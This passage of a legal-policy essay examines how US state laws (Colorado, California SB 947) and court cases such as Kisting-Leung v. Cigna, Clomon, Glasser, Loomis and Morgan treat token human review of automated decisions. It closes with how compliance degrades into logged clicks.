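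The manager's four minutes with the log are therefore part of the original decision. The act does not test them directly, but the company must describe them. The August draft rules would require it to tell the packer what part the software and any human reviewers played. One of the draft's examples is a landlord who discloses that an employee reviewed a score "along with the system inputs", which is almost exactly what the manager did. The draft treats this as a fair description of the review, but not necessarily as evidence that the review was meaningful.

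Suppose the packer asks for reconsideration, and a second manager opens the same log and confirms the decision again. A textualist would start with "primary evidence". The log qualifies, since it is the raw record rather than the software's conclusion. But the supervisor's note is also relevant and available, and nothing in the wording suggests that one piece of evidence is enough, so the review probably fails. It would probably pass if the note did not exist, because "available" implies that a reviewer need not go out and investigate.

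The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to apply. "Default" describes a habit, so one confirmation proves little and a textualist would want to see many. If the second manager has confirmed all 300 recommendations, an investigator has reason to question the manager, though all 300 may have been right.

This act's purpose is clearer than that of the other four rules, although no clause states it. The act lets people request a review after a bad outcome and places that review next to a right to correct wrong data, which suggests that legislators wanted people to be able to contest decisions. A purposive enforcer would conclude that the second manager had to hear the packer's side, or at least read whatever she sent. On that view, a review of the log alone fails even if the file is empty, which is the case where the two readings differ.

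The attorney general's final rules may settle some of this. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the August draft specifies who is qualified to conduct a review and what records a company must keep. Ogletree Deakins (2026) adds that the draft reinforces the reviewer's independence, which would count against a second manager who reports to the first. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures by 1 January 2027.

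Enforcement will probably start gently. In any action before 2030, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to cure a curable violation, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. He objects that the promise is not binding and that the department has left those words undefined. His complaint is reasonable, because a company cannot tell whether 300 quick confirmations would count as egregious.

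### SB 947 and the meaning of "corroborate"

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers the packer's situation most directly. Its definition of an automated decision system follows New York's Local Law 144 almost word for word but omits "substantially", so the system need only "assist or replace" human discretion. Employers in California therefore cannot avoid the law, as those in New York can, by arguing that their system does not substantially assist a decision.

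However, a threshold reappears later in the text. Under the version that CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The law does not define "primarily". Suppose a software score has 30% of the weight and four other factors have 17.5% each. The score would count as substantial in New York because it outweighs every other criterion. In California, an employer could argue that it did not rely "primarily" on a factor with less than a third of the weight.

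Two official legislative analyses and the final text show that the duty to corroborate got weaker as the bill moved through the California Legislature.

| Version | When the duty applied | What the human had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Whenever the output helped with the decision | Conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information |
| Later | When the employer primarily relied on the output | The same |
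| Signed | When the employer primarily relied on the output | Corroborate, using the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information" |

Khan's survey, published in August, described a version of the bill that still required independent evidence. The signed law lists personnel files, work product and witness interviews as things a reviewer may use, but the word "or" makes them optional. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) also reads the bill as letting an employer corroborate using the system's own data.

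A textualist would therefore have to conclude that the packer's manager complied. The legislators expressly permitted corroborating a claim by rereading the figures that produced it, though in ordinary English that is poor corroboration. Nor did the company rely "solely" on the system. The definition of a system excludes databases and datasets, so a manager who reads the log is looking at something other than the system. The permission to use the system's data would also be pointless if using it counted as sole reliance. The same textualist would find that a click alone does not comply, because a manager who never opens the log has corroborated nothing.

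An enforcer who reads the rule by its purpose would ask what corroboration is for. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, describes the bill's aim as human oversight "to prevent abuses". Reading the log might reveal that the software had confused two packers or added up the minutes wrongly, but it could not reveal a faulty scanner, because the scanner produced the log. Dismissing someone because of a faulty scanner looks like the kind of abuse the bill's author had in mind.

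Legislators considered requiring an independent investigation and removed the requirement, so Manning's argument about legislative deals applies fully. An enforcer who demanded the personnel file in every case would give the bill's supporters something they had lost. The best argument from purpose is narrower. The law forbids an employer to use an output that the reviewer has found "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", and a reviewer can hardly judge whether data are complete by looking at the data alone. But the provision applies once a reviewer has reached that conclusion and does not require anyone to look further. Under the current wording the manager should probably win, though that result is uncomfortable.

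Once an enforcer shows that an employer used a system, the employer would still have to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. The Amsterdam judges placed a similar burden on Uber, but the California text states the burden explicitly. The clause on proof contains a drafting error, however. It applies when an employer used a system to make "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", and the word "deactivation" is left over from earlier versions that covered the deactivation of workers' accounts. A literalist could argue that the burden therefore never shifts for dismissals. A textualist should not accept this, because the same sentence ends by referring to a "disciplinary or termination decision", and dismissing somebody for idleness is discipline in any case.

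The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue. The employer must also tell the dismissed employee that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, but need not say what the human looked at.

The same company may have to meet both Californian tests, because SB 947 leaves the privacy regulations in force. The manager's review is enough to corroborate the dismissal under SB 947, whose test uses "or", but it probably does not count as human involvement under the privacy regulations, which require review of both the output and any other relevant information.

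### Federal attempts to override state rules

Some of these rules could still disappear. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also criticised Colorado's 2024 act for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a federal court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress can also override state statutes, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

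The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce that act while its replacement was pending. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit might also delay the new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still open in early October. The new act concentrates on notices, corrections and human review, so the order's main criticism no longer fits it very well. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado act and the California regulations to apply from 1 January 2027.

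SB 947 starts later and covers a narrower subject. It also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal requirements on aircraft development, defence and space, which removes one likely source of conflict.

### For and against defining the human's role

The best argument for definitions is that they tell companies in advance what they must do. A warehouse company that reads California's privacy regulations can train its managers to interpret scores, put the personnel file on the screen and give managers power to refuse, all before any investigation. It would have to guess what was required if the law mentioned only "human involvement", as Virginia's law on criminal justice does. Definitions also make it easier to punish token review fairly, because a reviewer who clicked without looking cannot claim to have done the required analysis.

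These definitions should also make enforcement more uniform. They probably do within a single rule, but they have made it less uniform across rules, since the same four-minute review with the same log would probably pass some of these tests and fail others. Crenshaw asks Colorado's officials for rules that fit better with other federal and state frameworks. A company that operates in several states may adopt the strictest test everywhere, but it first has to work out which test is strictest.

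The case against defining human involvement is that a definition shows businesses the least they can do. The National Law Review presents California's test as a "human involvement" exception that lets a company avoid "burdensome compliance activities". This is accurate legal advice, but it also encourages a company to decide which duties it wants to escape and then find the cheapest reviewer who meets the definition. This reviewer has attended a short course, sees two documents on the screen, and has a job description that mentions authority to refuse. Whether any packer is better off depends on things the definition leaves out, such as how many cases the reviewer handles in an hour.

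How much a badly drafted definition matters depends on what a business gains by meeting it. In New York, and under California's privacy regulations, enough human involvement exempts the software from the rules altogether, so a business has much to gain from doing the minimum. Under SB 26-189, the company has the same duties no matter who confirmed the dismissal, and the packer decides whether to ask for a review. A bad definition does less damage there because companies have less reason to design their process around it.

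A rule can define the human's work and also state its aim. SB 947 could have required a human to corroborate the decision "so as to detect errors in the output or in the data behind it". The manager's four-minute review would then fall short, because nobody can find a faulty scanner by rereading what it recorded.

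## American courts and token human review

American judges have barely begun to interpret the new state definitions of human involvement, some of which do not apply until 2027. But they have long heard cases about doctors, lawyers, employees, judges and officials who signed work done by a machine or by someone else. These older cases do not bind a court reading the new rules, and most had nothing to do with AI, but they are the best evidence of when an American court will accept a click as human review.

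### Doctors who sign off denials

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is the nearest American equivalent to the bank employee who clicks "approve". Cigna, a health insurer, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the treatment on a bill matches the patient's diagnosis. Patients sued in July 2023, a few months after the news organisation ProPublica reported on the system. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors "sign off on the denials in batches" without any real involvement. It also alleges that in two months of 2022 the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which would total about 100 hours.

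Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It also said that the system was designed to speed up approvals. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

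The case depends on the wording of the patients' insurance policies and a California statute. According to the patients, the policies said that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Under the statute, "no individual" may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary, except a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues.

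Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had presented its full evidence, so Judge Dale Drozd had to assume that most of the allegations were true. Cigna argued that even by the patients' account, its doctors used the system, so a medical director had made each decision. Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that even if he deferred to Cigna's interpretation of the plan as far as the law allows, the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected the same argument about the statute, adding that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

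Drozd reached this result without asking whether the doctor was there to catch errors, consider the patient's circumstances or take the blame. The plan left the decision to a medical director, and someone who approves a batch of denials without reading them has not decided anything. The patients also did not have to show that Cigna should have paid. If their allegations are true, Cigna broke the plan's terms even if every denial was correct. Drozd dismissed their separate claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he let the claim about the process continue.

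The statute supports the patients' case less clearly than the plan does. Read literally, it stops unqualified *individuals* from denying care, and software is not an individual. Drozd did not discuss this. He took the statute to require a licensed professional, and wrote later in the order that Californians could no longer buy cheaper insurance under which "anyone or anything" else decides. That is surely the sensible reading, since legislators who distrusted unqualified clerks would hardly have let software decide alone. But it relies on some idea of the doctor's purpose, which the statute supplies by requiring competence in the clinical issues.

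The order does not show what would happen if Cigna's version were true. If a policy covers a test for only three diagnoses and the bill lists a fourth, a director may need only a minute to compare the diagnosis code with the policy and decide the claim. A patient could reply that the file would have revealed a clerk's mistake in the code. Whether the director must open the file depends on whether the director's job is to apply the policy or to find such mistakes, and the phrase "by a Medical Director" does not settle that.

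The order also shows how hard it is for patients to find out who or what decided their claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that everyone whose claim PxDx denied receives a specific type of letter, and that three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had none. Those three had no contrary evidence, so Drozd dismissed their legal claims about PxDx.

By August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask in October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and the last brief on that request would follow in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over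 PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and no court has yet determined what Cigna's doctors did.

### Lawyers' signatures on debt letters

Judges in debt collection cases went further than Drozd by inferring what a lawyer had to do from little more than a signature. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to imply falsely that a communication is "from an attorney", but it does not require a lawyer to review anything.

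In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York considered letters that a collection agency had sent to debtors in enormous numbers, each with a printed copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the form of the letters but had not read the debtors' files or seen the individual letters. The court held that the signature implied he had formed an opinion about how to handle each debtor's case. He had not, so the letters were not really "from" him. Later courts called the requirement "meaningful" attorney involvement, adding an adjective that the legislators had not written, as European regulators did with Article 22 of the GDPR.

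The American judges had a clearer reason for requiring meaningful review. A debtor is more likely to pay when a lawyer writes, because the letter suggests that a lawyer has looked at the debt and thinks it worth pursuing. In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago wrote that such a debtor "knows the price of poker has just gone up". The law is meant to stop collectors from misleading people, so the judges could decide how much review was necessary by considering what a reader would assume the lawyer had done.

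In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a federal judge in New Jersey had evidence of the kind of brief review alleged against Cigna. The law firm's electronic records showed that a lawyer spent four seconds on the complaint against Bock, one of 673 he reviewed that day. The judge held that filing it was misleading because a lawyer's signature on a lawsuit implies that the lawyer has exercised some professional judgment. An appeals court later sent the case back on the separate question of whether Bock had suffered the kind of injury required to sue in federal court.

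This line of cases is less demanding than it looks. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), a law firm sent a letter on its letterhead but stated that no attorney had personally reviewed the account, and the same New York appeals court found nothing misleading. Token review was lawful if the firm admitted to it. In 2018, the federal consumer bureau lost a case in Ohio against the law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis. After a trial, the judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved in collecting debts, although they did not study each account before a letter went out. Their work was closer to supervising a process, which Baum and Laux distinguish from taking part in each decision.

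Cigna's patients and these debtors had both received an assurance, explicit or implied, that a professional had considered their case. A bank that writes "we have refused your application" gives no such assurance. A Californian employer will come closer to giving one once SB 947 applies, because it must tell a dismissed worker that a human corroborated the decision. If nobody did, the notice would be false in much the same way as the letter Clomon received, though debt collection law would not apply to it.

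### Workers who click "Make Call"

Telephone marketing provides the clearest American record of companies adding a human to escape a rule about automation. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system" to call mobile phones. It defines this system as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. A caller owes at least $500 for each illegal call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

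For about twelve years, everyone seems to have understood the definition to cover only machines that generated numbers. Marketers then moved to calling lists of chosen people. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, estimated that telemarketers attempted 104 million calls a day in 2002, up from 18 million in 1991. In 2003 the FCC worried that new technology would defeat the Act's purpose, so it extended the definition to "predictive dialers", which call many numbers at once and estimate how many employees will be free to talk. It reasoned that these machines had the same "basic function" as the older ones, "to dial numbers without human intervention". The law firm WSGR blames ambiguous statements by the FCC for the courts' long struggle with the definition.

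The words "human intervention" do not appear in the definition. The FCC had derived them from its view of the Act's purpose, and adding human intervention was an obvious way for businesses to avoid the rule. Hilton Grand Vacations' *Brief in Opposition* (2021), which asks the Supreme Court not to hear a case against the company, frankly describes the choice. Businesses could keep their automated equipment and risk lawsuits, or use "more expensive, less efficient equipment that required human intervention". The company, which sells timeshares and discounted holidays, chose the second option.

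Its system used dialling agents, who seem to have been there mainly to click a button, and selling agents. A dialling agent saw a customer's name and number, some figures on how busy the sales staff were, and a button labelled "Make Call". When the agent clicked it, a server dialled the number, and if somebody answered, the system passed the call to a selling agent.

Melanie Glasser received thirteen of these calls and sued, hoping to represent others too. According to the trial court's opinion in *Glasser v. Hilton* (2018), she argued that the click only put a number in a queue and that a computer did the dialling. She lost there and again in the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Co* (2020). The majority held that the Act does not cover machines that merely dial from a list. They added that the company would have won anyway, because an employee's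 choice started every call. One judge disagreed about lists but agreed about the click.

Hilton Grand Vacations quotes the ruling as saying that the system required "meaningful human interaction". European regulators use "meaningful" to exclude clicks like the dialling agent's. The two positions are compatible because the American judges were asking whether the machine dialled by itself, and a person can prevent that without thinking about the customer. The judges' comparison with telling a smartphone to call a stored contact is less convincing, because somebody who phones a friend has decided whom to call, whereas the dialling agent took the next name the software offered.

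A purposive judge could have decided either way. If the Act was meant to limit the number of calls, the click helped a little, because an agent who clicked every ten seconds could start only 360 calls an hour, and the company would have to hire another agent to start more. If the Act was meant to spare people unwanted calls, the click did not protect Glasser from them.

Judges also considered how much each click triggered. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), the federal appeals court in New York held that a nightclub's texting software was automatic even though a person had to press "send", because one press sent the message to a whole list. By that reasoning, a doctor who signs several hundred denials at once is in a weaker position than an agent who clicks once for each customer. The test is crude, though, because an insurer could meet it by making the doctor click once for each denial.

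The Supreme Court then made the clicks irrelevant in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about unwanted text messages that Facebook sent to a number in its database. Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the justices unanimously held that an autodialler must be able to store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator. Noah Duguid had argued that such machines were obsolete. The justices replied that this did not justify "eschewing the best reading" of the definition and that his quarrel was with Congress (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2021).

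Duguid had suggested human intervention as a way to keep ordinary smartphones out of his broader definition. In a footnote that the law firm Severson quotes, the justices declined to turn the Act into a "difficult line-drawing exercise" about how much automation is too much. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, concluded that human intervention was "no longer relevant". Hilton Grand Vacations had been paying people to meet a requirement that was not in the statute. A company without a number generator can now dial a list of customers with nobody clicking, although a separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices still applies.

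The footnote is of limited help to companies interpreting the new state rules. The justices could avoid deciding how much automation is too much because the definition did not require them to, but a judge applying California's phrase "without human involvement" cannot avoid that question. The case is a more serious warning to federal agencies, especially since *Loper Bright* ended deference to their interpretations. If an agency adds a condition about human involvement to a statute that does not mention it, companies may satisfy the condition with little effort and a court may later remove it.

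These disputes suggest a pattern in how wording affects token review.

| What the text regulated | What the human did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Determinations "by a Medical Director" | Allegedly approved batches at 1.2 seconds each | The patients' claim survived |
| Letters "from an attorney" | Approved the form of the letter but not the individual case | The lawyer lost |
| An "automatic" dialling system | Clicked once for each call | The company won |
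| Equipment with a number generator | Nothing that mattered | The company won |

In the first two disputes, the text described something a professional does, so the judges asked whether the professional had done it. In the other two, the text described a machine, and a human's involvement mattered only as evidence that the machine was not automatic, or did not matter at all. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers "solely automated" decisions, and New York City's law on hiring software resemble the second pair, which helps to explain why a literal reading of them favours the company. The Platform Work Directive's phrase "taken by a human being" and Colorado's right to a review resemble the first pair.

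This is only a tendency, since the Amsterdam judges read "solely" so that symbolic review did not count as human involvement. Legislators can also combine the two approaches, as California's privacy regulators did when they regulated a technology but specified what a human must do for a decision to fall outside the rules.

### A judge who would have passed the same sentence

A rule's wording helps less when a human clearly acted and the dispute is over how much the software influenced the result. That was the problem in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal case.

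Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with groups of similar offenders. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

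The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must carry warnings, including that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders too harshly.

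Unlike the autodialler judges, these justices knew what they wanted the human to do. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to an individualised sentence, so the judge's job is to consider what a group score cannot capture. The state's corrections department had told its staff to expect to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a judge who had seen 200 scores would have disagreed with about 20, and one who had never departed from a score would have had something to explain. The court cited the forecast to encourage judges to use their discretion, but it didn't ask anyone to count how often they disagreed with the scores.

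The justices relied partly on the sentencing judge's statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores and that they had only reinforced his other findings. They concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. Even if he was honest, his statement is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what they would have thought if they had not seen a number, and he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The transcript of the original hearing is better evidence, because there he discussed the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public.

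The independent factors were not fully independent of the COMPAS score. One was Loomis's criminal history, which COMPAS also relies on heavily to calculate risk. The judge could have relied on that record without seeing a score, and in that sense it supported the sentence separately. But when a human and a program both start from the same arrests, their agreement adds little. A bank employee who justifies a refusal by citing "low score and missed payments" has the same problem if the software calculated the score from the missed payments.

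Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack used a dictionary to distinguish "consider", which means to observe or weigh, from "rely", which means to depend on. She wrote that judges may consider a score but that due process forbids them to rely on it. The distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who relied on a score and one who only considered it might give identical reasons. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeals court something to check. She admitted that her court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let its developer file a brief.

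*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report republished by Urban Milwaukee, quotes the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, who doubted that judges could follow the court's instructions. He said that, other things being equal, a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely.

*Loomis* is a poor precedent for the bank's five-second click, since the defendant had a lawyer, a hearing and a constitutional right to individual treatment. It is more useful for understanding how courts interpret the word "determinative". In *OQ*, the CJEU asked whether a score played a "determining role" and looked at what the banks usually did with low scores, while the Wisconsin justices looked at what one judge said about one case. The Wisconsin test is much easier to pass, because a reviewer who agrees with the software can nearly always name another reason for the decision.

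### Officials who sign what others prepared

The best-known American statement against token review is "The one who decides must hear," from the first of several Supreme Court cases called *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum prices that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The statute allowed him to do this only after a "full hearing". The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him.

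The Court held that, if this was true, there had been no proper hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the officer who decides must consider and appraise the evidence. Here too, the wording assigned a task to a person, and signing was no substitute for doing it. But Hughes allowed subordinates to collect, sift and analyse the evidence first. An official today could argue that software may do the same, and that reading an accurate summary counts as considering the evidence.

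The agents then had to prove their allegation. The Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to thousands of pages, read the agents' brief and discussed the case with his staff. In 1938 the Court set his order aside for a different reason. The agents had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. The Court added that judges should not probe an official's mental processes if he gave the hearing the law requires. Lawyers later questioned Wallace at length about how he reached a subsequent decision in the dispute, and in 1941 the Court said he should never have had to answer. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he decided a case, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

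There are good reasons for the rule. Officials make thousands of decisions, and few would have time for other work if every losing party could question them under oath. They might also stop discussing cases candidly with their staff. But the rule means that outsiders can seldom enforce the duty that "the one who decides must hear". If an official made formal findings at the time of the decision, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows questions about the official's reasoning only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". People who suspect token review therefore need other evidence of what the official did before they can question the official.

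A federal appeals court applied this rule in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974). A new head of the Food and Drug Administration had approved long and contested regulations within about two weeks of taking office. Opponents doubted that he had had time to consider their objections and wanted to question him. The judges ruled that a fast signature on a very long file, which helped to defeat the lawyer in *Bock*, did not justify even questioning the official.

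Suppose a benefits official signs 600 software-drafted refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. A claimant sees one letter with plausible reasons, an official's name and no sign of bad faith. Computer logs might show the pace, and the claimant could argue that the *Morgan* rule protects what officials think, not which files they open. That distinction seems fair, but courts normally review a decision on the record the agency compiles, and an agency has little reason to include its logs.

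*Overton Park* still lets a court require officials to explain a decision, by testifying if necessary, if they gave no explanation when they made it. Courts could lose this useful option if software writes fluent reasons for every decision. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, for example, every claimant would receive a software-drafted explanation whether or not the referee had thought about the case.

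Courts occasionally question whether an official explanation is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. But the challengers had obtained internal emails and testimony that few benefit claimants could get.

Private companies have no comparable protection. The patients suing Cigna can demand its documents, question its witnesses and compare its policies with what its doctors did. If state officials used the same software and approved refusals at the same speed, a claimant challenging a refusal would probably need a leaked log or an employee willing to disclose what happened before a judge allowed any questioning.

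## How human review becomes box-ticking

Claimants and regulators can often demand a company's records, but the company decides what to record, usually with an inspector or a judge in mind. This often leads to box-ticking compliance, in which a company meets the form of a duty and has records to show it, but doesn't achieve the duty's purpose. This can happen without dishonesty, when several people each make a sensible decision about a small part of the process and together reduce a required review to clicking a button.

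### From a vague duty to a logged click

Suppose a new law requires a bank to arrange "appropriate human review" of loan refusals but does not state what the review should achieve. The bank's software recommends 1,200 refusals a day.

The compliance team has to make sure the bank can prove, perhaps years later, that it obeyed the rule. It can't prove that a review was appropriate without knowing what the review was for, so it chooses proxies it can measure. It assigns a named reviewer to every refusal, gives the reviewers an hour of online training and has the software log each approval. These steps are sensible, and a bank that couldn't name its reviewers would be in a much worse position.

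An operations manager then decides how many reviewers to hire. At ten minutes a file, one person can review 48 files in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs 25 people. But the compliance team's instructions do not mention ten minutes, so the manager may hire fewer people to stay within budget.

| Reviewers | Files each per day | Time per file | Refusals with a named, trained reviewer and a logged approval |
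|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| 5 | 240 | 2 minutes | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 24 seconds | 1,200 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a manager who hires five reviewers instead of 25 saves 20 salaries with no recorded loss. The manager then sets each reviewer a target of 240 files a day, and a reviewer who phones an applicant for ten minutes falls five files behind.

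The last step is up to the enforcer. An inspector asks for evidence of human review, and the bank produces names, certificates and a log of 1,200 approvals per working day. If the inspector accepts them, the bank learns that these records satisfy the law in practice, and other banks will copy its system. If the inspector also asks how long each reviewer had the file open, the bank may not know, because its compliance team asked only for a log of approvals.

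Crootof and colleagues trace the problem to legislators, whose strategy they describe as "slap a human in it". A legislator who notices that software lacks judgment adds a person who has some, and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what men are better at and what machines are better at. It is a mistake because people work differently once software is involved. The five reviewers with 240 files each, for example, may not have time to use their judgment, even if it is excellent.

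### Staying outside a precise rule

A more precise law would prevent some of this, but it would also show businesses exactly where the duty stops. In *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, McBarnet (2006) uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of the law while avoiding what it is meant to achieve. Suppose a company must include in its accounts the debts of any firm in which it owns more than half the shares. A company that wants to hide a firm's debts will own exactly half, which obeys the rule but leaves investors unaware of the debts. McBarnet had developed the idea with Christopher Whelan in earlier work on tax and accounting, and *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* cites their 1991 work on how hard it is to separate lawful tax avoidance from evasion.

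New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar boundary, because employers decide how much weight to give their hiring software. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined how employers used that discretion. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 trained students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

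| | Employers | Published a bias audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have emailed the notice, published an audit where nobody could find it, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

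Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. Two employers with identical software can have different duties because one describes its recruiters as more influential. Some companies told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on software, but sole reliance is only one of the ways a tool can fall under the rule. Another company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

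The published audits looked good. Of their 386 ratios comparing how often the software favoured different groups, only nine fell below 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. A bad ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so the employer has a good reason to avoid publishing it by claiming that its recruiters had the final say.

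*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU later withdrew. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role. This encouraged companies to say their systems had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", and the comparison is fair when a company advertises a human reviewer but has no evidence that the reviewer affects anything.

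### When enforcers accept the records

Paperwork protects an organisation only if enforcers accept it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They also relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

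Some of the 17 potential problems may not be violations. The result is more worrying because the department was checking bias audits rather than human review. A second reader can check the numbers in a bias audit, but a log of approvals contains almost nothing to check. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations and will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations should help, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can see what the recruiter sees.

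American judges have made a similar mistake for decades. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to prevent it, and many set up grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had such structures. They call this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what judges think it requires. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little clout and when they had to rule on something they could not observe.

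Both conditions are common in disputes about human review. A refused loan applicant rarely has much influence, and nobody can observe whether a reviewer was thinking.

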